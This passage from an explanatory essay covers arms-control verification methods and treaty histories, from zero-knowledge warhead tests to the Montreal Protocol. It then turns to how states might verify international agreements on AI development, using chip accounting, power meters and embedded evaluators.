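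Philippe and colleagues also worked out how often a host could escape detection. If n is the number of items, including one genuine reference, and β is the chance that a mismatched test fails to catch a fake, the host's best chance in one round is

1/n + β(1 − 1/n)

For ten items and β = 0.1, that is 19 per cent. A second independent round would cut it to less than 4 per cent. The host might still think the risk worth taking if the penalty for being caught were small.

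Sandia National Laboratories held a tabletop exercise on the method in September 2014. *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, a review by a Sandia panel (Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues), raised several objections. The test shows only that objects match, so a set of identical empty containers would pass unless one item was known to be a real warhead. Inspectors would also have to keep that reference warhead under watch between inspections.

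An honest host could also lose secrets through a mistake. If the neutron source failed to switch on in the example above, the detectors would show 600, 750 and 300, and the inspector could subtract each number from 1,000 to recover the image. A slightly misplaced warhead would reveal edges in the image. Even errors too small to notice in one test could add up over many. Repeating a cryptographic test takes a computer almost no time, but each neutron test could take tens of minutes or hours, so the parties can't simply repeat it until all doubt has gone.

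### Hiding the measurement behind a foil

Another weakness of the original neutron image as a test is that it mainly shows how much material blocks the beam, so a well-chosen substitute for plutonium might look the same. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) looked for a measurement that would distinguish isotopes.

Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian (2017), in *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence*, used a beam of high-energy X-rays. Each isotope absorbs X-rays at its own energies. The beam passes through the object and then hits a foil that contains the same isotopes in amounts only the host knows. The foil re-emits X-rays at those energies, and shielded detectors record them. The inspector cannot tell whether a weak signal means that the object contains a lot of an isotope or that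 the foil contains little. But two identical objects should give the same signal as long as nobody changes the foil.

The researchers used plates of depleted uranium to stand in for a warhead and replaced some or all of the uranium with lead to make fakes. They compared each measurement with the first measurement of the genuine object and expressed the difference in standard deviations, a unit of expected random variation. A second measurement of the genuine object differed by 1.7 standard deviations, mostly because the beam changed from day to day. The three fakes made entirely of lead differed by 7.9 to 10.7, and one with half its uranium replaced differed by 4.6. An alarm set at 3 would have caught all four fakes, but one set at 5, which would almost never reject a genuine warhead, would have missed the fake with half its uranium.

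Real warheads are thicker than these plates, and the isotopes that matter most give weaker signals. The researchers estimated that a purpose-built facility costing about $5 million could check a uranium design in 15 to 20 minutes from each angle, but might need about five hours for the hardest plutonium design. They acknowledged that their method is not strictly zero-knowledge, because an inspector might combine several signals to work out part of the design. They suggested adding plates of secret thickness to the object, so that the inspector could estimate only the combined thickness of the object and plates.

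In *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, Engel and Danagoulian (2019) showed that neutrons could also be used to verify warheads. Their technique responds to both isotopes and geometry, and again uses a physical layer of unknown composition to hide the measurement.

### Simpler electronics and digital ledgers

In 2026 Kowitt and colleagues, from MIT and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, returned to the information barrier and tried to make one simple enough to inspect. Their device contains no software and has about 500 ordinary parts, such as resistors and transistors, each about a centimetre across. Only 15 of the parts handle the raw detector signal, and the others pass on timing signals or counts.

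The device distinguishes neutrons by energy using their arrival times, since faster neutrons reach a detector sooner. Uranium-235 strongly absorbs neutrons of one particular energy, which arrive between 54 and 58 microseconds after the source fires a pulse. The circuit counts neutrons in that period and in a later one in which uranium absorbs little, and discards the rest. The inspector sees only the two counts, displayed by a row of lights, and the time the measurement took. The more uranium-235 the object contains, the lower the ratio of the first count to the second. Adding a uranium foil whose thickness the inspector doesn't know would hide the object's own ratio as well.

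Highly enriched uranium gave a ratio of 0.372, with an uncertainty of 0.008, and depleted uranium gave 0.482, with an uncertainty of 0.016. The difference is about six standard deviations:

(0.482 − 0.372) / √(0.008² + 0.016²) ≈ 6

This was an easy test, since the real sample was 91.7 per cent uranium-235 and the fake contained almost none. The team left out data from days when the neutron source was unstable. It has not yet tried plutonium, realistic warhead shapes or fakes with the right isotopes in the wrong shape. The simple circuit also does not fully solve the trust problem, because either side could still tamper with the detector, power supply or cables.

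Chinese researchers are also working on the problem. Kowitt and colleagues cite a 2025 study from the China Institute of Atomic Energy that combines a zero-knowledge test with deep learning. The study is notable because China has never accepted a treaty limit on its warheads, though research by a state laboratory doesn't show that the Chinese government wants one.

*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) describes a way to track warheads without publishing where they are. A state would issue an encrypted record that others could not read and that the state could not later change unnoticed. It could then prove mathematically that its records met a treaty's limits. The prototype includes a Russian standard for scrambling data, so that Moscow would not have to rely only on American methods. The software can check only that the records are consistent, so inspectors would still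 have to confirm that the records matched real warheads and that no other warheads existed.

### What inspectors have used

Under treaties, inspectors have used only the simpler instruments. Kowitt and colleagues write that no state has yet tried to verify nuclear warhead dismantlement under an agreement with another state.

| Method | What the inspector learns | Where people have used it |
|---|---|---|
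| X-ray at the factory gate | Whether a canister holds a permitted missile | INF Treaty |
| Neutron count outside a canister | Whether the pattern fits one warhead or three | INF Treaty |
| Unique identifiers | Which declared missile or bomber this is | START, New START |
| Absence measurement | That an object is not nuclear | START, New START |
| Electronic information barrier for warheads | Pass or fail | Development projects and exercises |
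| Preloaded bubble detectors | Whether two objects match | Laboratory, with aluminium and steel |
| X-rays and a secret foil | Whether two disguised signals match | Laboratory, with depleted uranium and lead |
| Simple circuit and a secret foil | Two neutron counts | Laboratory, with uranium |

The laboratory methods still need tests on real warheads, which only governments can arrange. Vavrek and colleagues wanted American and possibly Russian weapons laboratories to take part, since university researchers cannot work with classified designs. Such tests would show how often a genuine warhead fails inspection and how much a failed inspection reveals. Inspectors would still need a first trusted warhead, which a government would have to let them take from its own forces.

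## How much the technology explains: agreements made, refused and broken

How much a verification tool explains an agreement depends on what the two sides would have done without it. Without satellites, the United States could not have counted Soviet missile silos in 1972 and would probably not have signed SALT I. The INF Treaty can't have depended in the same way on the X-ray machine outside the Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk, because American inspectors were still arguing with the Soviets over how to use it in 1990, more than two years after the leaders signed the treaty.

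The table addresses this question for eleven agreements. It dates each tool from the year it first worked in the field. These dates are rough because most tools kept improving for years afterward.

| Agreement | Tool | Tool worked | Agreement made | Did the agreement need it? | How the agreement fared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | Spies and newspapers | Long before | 1922 | Yes, but nothing new | Limited battleships until the mid-1930s |
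| Partial Test Ban Treaty | Aircraft collecting radioactive dust | 1949 | 1963 | Yes, as Moscow refused most inspections | In force |
| Biological Weapons Convention | None | – | 1972 | Signed without one | The Soviet Union secretly broke it |
| SALT I | Photographic satellites | 1960 | 1972 | Yes | Lasted, with disputes, until it expired in 1977 |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty | Distant seismometers | Late 1960s | 1974 | Yes | In force since 1990, after years of accusations |
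| INF Treaty | Inspectors with X-ray and neutron detectors | 1988–90 | 1987 | Needed inspectors; signed before the detectors were ready | Eliminated almost 2,700 missiles; ended in 2019 |
| Montreal Protocol on ozone | Air sampling | 1970s | 1987 | No, states report their own production | Air samples exposed new emissions in 2018, which then fell |
| Disarmament terms for Iraq | Inspectors and swipe samples | 1991 | 1991 | Yes | Iraq disarmed, but the United States invaded in 2003 |
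| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | Distant seismometers | Late 1960s | 1996 | Yes | Never in force |
| Additional Protocol on nuclear safeguards | Swipe samples | 1991 | 1997 | Partly, as it also widened inspectors' access | States can refuse it |
| New START | Satellites and inspectors | 1960 and 1988 | 2010 | Yes | Suspended in 2023, expired in 2026 |

When the verification technology came first, an agreement often took many years to follow. Filter paper caught dust from the first Soviet bomb fourteen years before the ban on atmospheric tests. Corona took its first pictures twelve years before SALT I, though the gap is seven years if counted from 1965, when some American officials first thought they could verify launcher limits without inspectors.

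The two later test bans relied on much the same seismology. Governments signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty about six years after that seismology became good enough and the complete ban nearly thirty years after, so the seismology can't explain the difference in timing. Van der Vink and Paine attribute the delay to American administrations that wanted to keep developing warheads. A complete ban is harder to verify, since some tests are too small for any seismometer to detect, but no breakthrough in the 1990s solved that problem.

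### Battleships and spies

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the largest warships of Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy. It did not provide for inspectors, since spies and reporters could easily see a battleship under construction in an open shipyard. Britain's Admiralty, which ran the navy, thought inspection "clearly unnecessary" for counting ships or checking the size of their guns, according to documents that Coe and Vaynman cite.

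Spies were worse at judging a ship's weight. The Admiralty accepted that they would miss small excesses but was too confident that they would notice large ones. In the 1930s Germany agreed with Britain to keep its battleships to 35,000 tons, then built the *Bismarck* at about 41,000. British naval intelligence accepted the false German figure.

The naval limits, however, ended because Japan wanted equality with Britain and the United States, not because of cheating, so a better way of weighing ships would not have kept Japan in. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and the limits lapsed two years later.

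The same governments failed to limit armies and air forces. Conscription could quickly turn civilians into soldiers, and factories that made commercial aircraft could switch to bombers. Inspectors might have solved this problem. The Allies had closely supervised Germany's disarmament after the First World War, and Britain and France thought the supervision had worked.

Britain refused to accept similar inspections itself because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low. It had promised in the 1925 Treaty of Locarno to help defend France against a German attack, and inspectors would have shown the French how poorly equipped it was to keep that promise. The United States feared that Japanese inspectors would learn too much about its defences in the Philippines.

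This comparison is among Coe and Vaynman's best evidence. The same rivals, in the same years, limited the weapons they could watch from outside but not the others, so general hostility can't be the whole explanation. Other disputes also hurt the talks on armies, especially Germany's demand for equal treatment, and Hitler withdrew Germany from the disarmament conference in 1933.

Some deals were also possible despite the shortage of instruments. Coe and Vaynman note that the powers could have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, and that such a ban would have been easier to monitor. It may have disrupted ordinary life too much to be acceptable.

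### Iraq from 1991 to 2003

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and admit inspectors. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators concluded that Iraq had none of these weapons left and had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended.

Nobody outside Iraq could be sure of this at the time. Iraq had concealed most of its biological programme for years, and the inspectors learned of much of it only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in 1995 over a family quarrel. When American intelligence agencies concluded in 2002 that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons, they relied almost entirely on presumption. The lack of evidence did not reassure them because Iraq was good at hiding things.

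Coe and Vaynman give detailed evidence for their view that Iraq obstructed the inspectors to protect Saddam from a coup. Saddam's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office that concealed the weapons programmes also handled his personal security. The CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams while it was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him, and it reportedly used the visits to contact plotters. On captured tapes, Saddam and his officials discuss the danger that a new request from the inspectors posed to the regime.

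Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this danger Iraq would have accepted full inspections and there would have been no war. It is plausible that Iraq would have accepted the inspections, but doubtful that this would have prevented the war. Iraq readmitted inspectors in November 2002 under a resolution that opened the palaces to them. On 7 March 2003 the IAEA reported no sign of a revived nuclear programme. Hans Blix, who led the search for chemical and biological weapons, said he needed some months to finish. The United States invaded less than two weeks later.

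Saddam's removal had also been a national aim under American law since 1998, so he had little reason to expect that disclosure would end the pressure. Faster instruments might have shortened Blix's work, but the inspections were already producing evidence that Washington did not act on.

### A ban that nobody could check

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, bans the development and stockpiling of germ weapons but has no inspectors. A state that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. President Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, partly because his advisers thought they had little military use for a country with nuclear weapons. The United States therefore seemed to give up very little by joining a treaty that required others to do the same.

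The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme. Biopreparat, an apparently civilian organisation, employed many thousands of people on it. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States accused Moscow of breaking the treaty but could not prove it.

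A Soviet scientist who defected in 1989 described the programme from the inside, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992. That year the American biologist Matthew Meselson took a team to Sverdlovsk. They mapped where the victims had been and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. The method was simple, but the team needed access to the city, which it got only 13 years after the outbreak.

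Biological work is hard to verify because the same fermenter can produce a vaccine or a weapon. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that this overlap affects cooperation mainly by limiting what states can learn about each other under an agreement. Negotiators spent six years on an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, until the United States rejected their draft in 2001 on the grounds that it would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of American companies and biodefence programmes.

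In Coe and Vaynman's model, two rivals can rely on monitoring this weak only if neither has much to gain by cheating. Washington seems to have judged that no country had much to gain. Moscow disagreed, and for almost twenty years its rivals had no reliable way to find that out.

### CFC-11

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam. Each country reports its own production, and CFC-11 production was supposed to end everywhere by 2010. Scientists had been measuring CFC-11 in the air for research since the 1970s, and could use the measurements to check the reports.

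The annual emissions E follow from

E = ΔB + B/τ

where B is the amount in the atmosphere, ΔB is its change over a year, and τ is the gas's average lifetime, about 52 years. In the mid-2010s the air held roughly 5.4 million tonnes, so natural processes, mainly sunlight high in the atmosphere, destroyed about 104,000 tonnes a year. If the total fell by only 37,000 tonnes in a year, about 67,000 tonnes must have entered the air. Old foam and refrigerators still leak CFC-11, but their emissions should decline.

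In 2018 Stephen Montzka, of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, and colleagues reported that emissions had instead risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or a quarter, after 2012. They thought somebody was probably making the gas again. The worldwide figures could not show where, but stations in South Korea and Japan had recorded bursts of it when the wind blew from China. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced about 7,000 tonnes of the yearly increase to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces. Investigators from a campaign group had found Chinese foam makers who admitted using the gas.

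China stepped up its inspections. Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to roughly their level before the rise.

Detection led to a remedy here partly because the suspects were companies that wanted cheap foam. The Chinese government had accepted international money to close its CFC factories and had no military reason to protect the offenders. The sampling stations were outside China and posed no threat to its secrets, yet they were close enough to detect the emissions. Rigby's team could explain only about half of the global increase, because few stations were close enough to other possible sources.

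### Two verifiable treaties that ended

Russia broke the INF Treaty with a ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729. According to US intelligence, Russia first tested it from a fixed launcher to well over 500 km, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft, and then tested it over a shorter distance from a mobile launcher. Neither kind of test alone proved a violation, but together they showed that Russia had a mobile missile of banned range. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so the United States detected the violation by its own means.

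Russia denied the violation and made accusations of its own, including that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles. The United States left the treaty in August 2019. Trachtenberg's *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (2025) attributes the withdrawal to Moscow's cheating. Another motive was China, which had never joined. In 2017 the American commander in the Pacific told Congress that about 95 per cent of China's land-based missiles would have broken the treaty if China had been a member.

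Detected cheating does not have to end a treaty. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, note that the Soviet Union broke the ABM Treaty with a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, and SALT II with a new missile and encrypted test data. The United States went on to negotiate the INF Treaty and START while these disputes were unresolved, and the Soviet Union did not address the violations until 1989.

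The United States also left the ABM Treaty in 2002 because it wanted to build missile defences, although Russia was not seriously in breach. In 2020, citing Russian violations, it left the Open Skies Treaty, which let members fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory. Egel and Vaynman point out that these flights had provided valuable information in 2014, when Russia moved against Ukraine. Governments with similar evidence made different decisions, depending on what they wanted from the treaty.

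New START could be extended only once, by up to five years, and the two presidents did so in 2021. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation but promised to respect the treaty's limits. He complained that the West was helping Ukraine to strike Russian bomber bases while the United States asked to inspect them. The complaint fits the transparency–security trade-off, although it was also a convenient way to press Washington over the war.

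After the suspension, American inspectors could no longer check how many warheads individual missiles carried. In January 2025 the State Department reported that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for parts of 2024.

Technology better explains why a successor to New START is hard to write than why New START ended, since the treaty's checks had worked until the pandemic. Some analysts blame newer weapons for the end of treaties of this kind. According to *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification* (Rakotoarimanga, 2026), weapons such as hypersonic glide vehicles, which manoeuvre on their way to the target, largely fell outside New START. But Russia had counted its own glide vehicle, Avangard, under the treaty and shown it to American inspectors in 2019.

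### How much proof is enough

Coe and Vaynman's theory is much better at explaining which weapons governments limited than when treaties ended. They suspect that satellites and electronic eavesdropping help to explain why most arms-control agreements date from the second half of the twentieth century. Nuclear weapons and dozens of new states appeared in the same period, so the timing alone is weak evidence for this. The arms races they study account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. Their cases therefore matter, but that figure does not measure how much of the spending the trade-off caused.

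Allan Krass, who wrote SIPRI's 1985 book, put more weight on what each side is prepared to believe. One of his examples resembles the Carter administration's plan to move 200 missiles among 4,600 shelters and open some of the shelters to Soviet satellites. Suppose the satellites look into 460 shelters chosen at random. They should see about 20 missiles if the United States is honest and about 30 if it has secretly built 100 more. A count of 25 would fit both cases about equally well, so a Soviet analyst who was already 90 per cent sure of cheating would still be about 90 per cent sure, and a trusting colleague would remain just as trusting.

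Better monitoring could settle the matter. If the satellites could see into 1,840 shelters, the expected counts would be about 80 and 120, and random variation would rarely make one look like the other. So Krass's point is strongest where there is little evidence, as there was at Sverdlovsk and is for the alleged Chinese nuclear test of 2020.

He had another reason to doubt that more checking builds trust. In an experiment, supervisors watched one student worker closely and could hardly watch another, although both produced the same amount. When the supervisors later had to choose which student to watch, almost all chose the one they had already been watching. They suspected that this student had worked only because of the supervision.

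Governments can also set the standard of proof to get the result they want. The chief American negotiator at the SALT I talks said that Nixon told his team to demand on-site inspection if the Soviet Union proposed a ban on missiles with several independently aimed warheads. Nixon must have known that the Soviet Union would almost certainly refuse.

The political scientist Nancy Gallagher, who wrote *The Politics of Verification* (1999), also sees domestic politics as the main obstacle to arms control. The table gives this view considerable support, because it includes US decisions that the quality of the instruments does not explain. In 1963 the United States would not ban underground nuclear tests without on-site inspections, but it accepted a ban on tests in space that it knew would be hard to monitor. In 1972 it signed a ban on germ weapons with no inspections at all.

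The INF talks fit the arguments of Krass and Gallagher less well. American officials wanted that treaty, yet they settled for weaker inspections to protect their own secrets, as Coe and Vaynman would predict.

### Advantage and opposed aims

In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, Maurer (2018) argues that governments often use arms control to compete. In the Washington Naval Treaty, the United States secured ten tons of battleships for every six of Japan's. In return, it promised not to fortify its bases in the western Pacific, which left Japan stronger close to home.

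His main example is the ABM Treaty. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, believed the United States led in missile defence, and they wanted to exploit that lead. In August 1969 the first phase of their system survived in the Senate only because the vice-president broke a tie. They then backed low limits for both sides, to hold the Soviet Union to the level Congress was willing to fund. Once Congress seemed readier to pay, they asked for four American sites for every Soviet one.

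Some officials wanted to ban missile defences completely, which would have been easiest to verify because any test of a component would have been a violation. Those on Laird and Packard's side accepted that a partial limit would be harder to verify but preferred it so that American engineers could keep testing, and the government deliberately chose that option. Laird and Packard's side also insisted on a clause that let either party withdraw, which the United States used thirty years later.

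Coe and Vaynman object that even a state seeking superiority should want it at the lowest cost, so the wish for an advantage can't by itself prevent a deal. That is a fair objection about why deals fail, but Maurer's account explains more about what treaties contain and when governments leave them. Its weakness is that it is hard to prove wrong, because almost any treaty gives each side some advantage.

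Trachtenberg, a former Pentagon official, goes further, arguing that meaningful agreement is impossible because the United States wants to preserve the international order while Russia and China want to overturn it. He quotes the strategist Colin Gray's remark that arms control works best when it is least needed, and notes that the largest build-up of powerful Soviet missiles came after the ABM Treaty.

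Rivals can agree to limit arms without sharing a view of the world order, as long as each expects to gain from the particular limit. Washington and Moscow agreed the Partial Test Ban nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, and they were still rivals when the INF Treaty removed a whole class of missiles. Egel and Vaynman point out that states have signed agreements in both good and bad times. The ABM Treaty limited missile defences, so the later growth in Soviet offensive missiles did not break it.

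Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, offers a more modest version that fits New START better. Both sides must be open to a deal before verification matters, and he doubts that they are now. No recent crisis has frightened leaders as the Cuban missile crisis did. Officials in Moscow may also want to hold back arms control as leverage in talks about Ukraine, while American officials do not want to make concessions on Ukraine to get it.

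### Upheaval at home

Vaynman has since turned partly from monitoring to domestic politics. Her *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) counts about 225 arms-control agreements since 1713, only slightly more than the number of wars between states. She argues that political upheaval in a rival state makes an agreement more likely, even when nobody knows whether the new leaders are friendlier.

Suppose a government is 90 per cent sure that its rival would cheat, so it does not bother to negotiate. If a new leader takes over in the rival state and the government's estimate drops to 50 per cent, a deal may be worth the risk, but only with intensive monitoring. But upheaval makes states that already cooperate informally less sure of each other, so they write their understanding down, usually with light monitoring.

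Vaynman's 2014 dissertation, which has the same title, tested an earlier version of the argument on agreements from 1816 to 2007. Leadership changes and public unrest both made an agreement more likely, after she controlled for other causes.

The INF Treaty fits her argument well. At a meeting with President Reagan in September 1987, his advisers argued about whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate, and therefore how much verification the treaty needed. Mikhail Gorbachev's advisers had been studying Reagan's troubles after the Iran–Contra scandal, in which his officials had secretly sold arms to Iran. The complete test ban also fits, since the Soviet Union announced its testing moratorium in October 1991, weeks after a failed coup.

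SALT I fits less well. The American president had changed in 1969, but the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had been in power since 1964. Governments change so often that some upheaval precedes most treaties, so single cases are weaker evidence than her statistics. Recent American cases are also mixed. President Biden extended New START within weeks of taking office in 2021, but Donald Trump's return in 2025 did not lead to a successor treaty.

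Her argument still leaves a role for technology, because a suspicious government takes the risk of an agreement only if it can monitor the other side closely. Early research, like Sandia's before the INF Treaty, helps engineers have verification technology ready before the politics changes again.

### The deals that left no record

Governments signed ten of the eleven agreements in the table as treaties, and the UN imposed the other on Iraq. Failed talks leave fewer records, and a deal that nobody proposes may leave none. At the Washington conference in 1921, the American delegation recognised from the start that limits on armies would be difficult or impossible. Governments may drop many other ideas at that stage because they see no way to verify compliance. The table therefore probably understates how often the lack of a verification tool prevented a deal.

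Another bias makes the tools look more powerful than they were. Governments often pay for a verification tool because they already want an agreement. The United States expanded its seismology research after test-ban talks had begun, and Sandia built its neutron detector for a treaty that leaders had already signed. A treaty that follows such a tool may owe more to this political interest than to the tool.

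Corona and the dust-collecting aircraft are better tests, because the United States built both to spy and would have built them even with no prospect of a treaty. Each made an agreement possible without inspectors, but more than a decade passed before governments signed one. Two cases are too few to measure an average effect.

The evidence also comes mostly from the American side. American officials left thousands of declassified pages about why they accepted or refused inspections. For Soviet thinking, Coe and Vaynman have to rely on memoirs, some accounts of Politburo meetings and occasional public statements, so the reasons for Soviet refusals are less certain than the American reasons.

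## Verification tools for agreements on AI

In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked for tools to control the pace of AI development, although there was no treaty that would use them. They wanted engineers to start work before diplomats did. Sandia, by contrast, finished its neutron detector only after the two leaders had signed the INF Treaty.

### The calls of 2026

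Their open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", concerns automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. The signatories fear that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), they say the tools for slowing that progress do not yet exist, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. They did not name a particular tool. Fortune (2026) linked the request to verifying that a slowdown is happening and holding every company to the same rules at once. The commentator thezvi noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that the signatories wanted the means to slow down later, not a slowdown now.

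The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, responded to the letter with policy recommendations. It advised Washington to use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and advised national AI institutes to work together to build their technical capacity for verification. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a summary on the economics blog Noahpinion, describes the aim as "agreements between mutually distrustful parties".

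In September, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He proposed that every leading AI company admit "embedded evaluators", outside experts with access like that of employees, to check whether the company follows its stated safety practices. He called this the key step for making any commitment verifiable, and Anthropic committed to doing it. Two later steps would coordinate companies in democratic countries and then governments worldwide, including authoritarian ones.

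The plan gives much less detail on how to verify an agreement with China. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei would begin with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons, and might later add a "speed limit" on AI systems improving themselves. He thinks a full global pause is unlikely because verifying it would be extremely difficult. He also wants to keep advanced chips from China, whose companies compete with his.

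An embedded evaluator has a desk, a badge and a company laptop, far more access than American inspectors had outside the gate at Votkinsk. A company can grant that access to evaluators it trusts, but the American and Chinese governments seem very unlikely to grant it to each other's officials.

Later that month, the two governments announced an AI dialogue that would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which differ mainly in that Washington uses President Trump's term "super intelligence" and Beijing uses "AI". Both describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. Neither quoted passage mentions verification, but the channel can work without it because each government decides what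 to report.

Before the leaders met again in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent listed the dialogue's aims, which included sharing methods for testing advanced models and keeping human judgement in control, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. After the meeting, he said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this agreement. Compliance would also be very hard to check, because a satellite can photograph a missile launcher but cannot show whether an officer weighed a computer's advice or simply approved it.

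That month, Amodei outlined possible American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Its five principles include testing and auditing, embedded evaluators and speed limits to prevent full self-improvement. He reported that evaluators had begun work at Anthropic, and he still considered a pause infeasible and undesirable. The public may be less cautious about slowing AI. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) quotes an October poll which found that 64 per cent of American adults think AI is developing too fast.

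### What inspectors would have to check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that had not been peer reviewed, divides verification into four tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that a state's declared AI models came from the computing work it says produced them, and that the models have the properties the agreement requires. They also have to confirm that no undeclared work is happening in known data centres, and that the state has no hidden data centres or collections of chips.

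The paper covers only work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months. An agreement might, for example, limit the number of calculations that go into training a model. From 2023 to 2025 the US government used 10²⁶ operations as a threshold for reporting. A chip such as Nvidia's H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and if it achieves 40 per cent of that in practice, a run of this size takes

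10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 69 million chip-hours

or about 96 days on 30,000 chips. That gives inspectors a sizeable target, but a much shorter-lived one than a missile silo.

A data centre, like a missile silo, stays in one place, where a satellite can photograph it. But the same chips can train a new model one week and answer customers' questions the next, and the building looks the same from above either way. The finished model is a file that its owner can copy to another country within hours.

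Developers can divide a training run among several sites. Six centres with 5,000 chips each have the same capacity as one with 30,000, although the connections between them slow the work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a report from MIRI, concludes that inspectors might have to monitor even fairly small centres, because a state trying to break a ban on large runs would spread the work among them.

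Better methods also weaken a limit on computing over time. If developers needed half as much computing each year for the same result, a limit set today would, in three years, allow a model that today requires eight times that much computing. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit, and instruments can only verify compliance with the limit they set.

### Six layers

Baker and colleagues drew on earlier research and 18 expert interviews to propose six ways of detecting violations, which they call layers. Each layer is meant to be enough to verify an agreement by itself if fully developed.

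| Layer | How it would work | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chip keeps a protected log of what it ran | The most detailed view of a chip's work | Inspectors may not trust the manufacturer, and old chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | A device vetted by both sides compares the traffic between chips with the declared work | Could be added to existing chips | The strongest versions need new hardware beside the chip |
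| Power meters and similar sensors | Inspectors estimate total computing and compare it with the declared work | Could be added to existing data centres | Needs separate trusted computers and unsolved analysis |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in private | Nearly ready to use | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies in what staff tell them | Simple, with precedents | Some people lie well |
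| National intelligence | Spies, hackers and intercepted messages | One state can do it alone | Other states can't easily check the findings |

The case for using all six layers depends on their failing independently. If each layer missed half of all violations, independently of the others, one violation in 64 would escape all six. But a secret project with a few loyal staff might escape detection by whistleblowers, interviews and spies together. If those three are counted as one layer that also misses half, the figure rises to one in 16.

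The historical record supports the verification layers that rely on people. Defectors exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme and much of Iraq's, and an opposition group revealed the Iranian plant at Natanz. But these disclosures came years after the work began, and a large AI training run could finish in three months.

Baker and colleagues also warn that verification could leak secrets, slow innovation and concentrate power. Some chip features could also be used for enforcement, for instance to disable a chip, and Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action.

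### Counting chips, measuring their work and re-running a sample

Inspectors combine three methods. They count a state's chips to learn how much computing it could do, measure what the chips are doing, and test whether the state has described that work truthfully.

| | Chip accounting | Network or power measurement | Re-running declared work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Factory records, owners' declarations, inspectors' counts, signals from the chips | Traffic between chips, or electricity use, and the declared list of jobs | Sealed records of code, data and saved stages of a model |
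| Output | The location of each AI chip | Whether the activity fits the declared jobs | Whether a declared job gives the declared result |
| What could defeat it | Smuggling, unregistered chips, stolen chip keys | Tampered sensors, or jobs padded to hide others | Code or data designed to pass the test |
| Readiness and time | Visits could start at once if the host agreed; remote location needs better chip security | Under two years for one kind of device, longer for others | Years of research, and a data centre that both sides trust |

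Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of searching for secret data centres, because the supply chain for AI chips is narrow. Inspectors could count the chips in each declared centre and install cameras to make sure no one removes any.

Chips could also report their own location. A server sends a chip a message and times the reply. Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds can be no more than 300 km away. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem nearer. The weak point is the secret key each chip uses to sign its replies. Anyone who extracts the key can install it in another machine, which can then answer in the chip's place.

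Once inspectors know how many chips a state has, they can work out how much computing it could have done. A centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can account for 95 per cent of them, the remaining 360,000 are about half a per cent of what the run of 10²⁶ operations needs. But a state with a hundred such centres would have 36 million unexplained chip-hours a month, enough for the whole run in two months.

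Power meters help check the total computing done, because chips use more electricity when they work harder. Analysts then need to estimate how much computing the declared jobs should have taken. An owner could declare an inefficient job, run it more efficiently, and use the time saved for something else. Baker and colleagues list this estimate as an open research problem.

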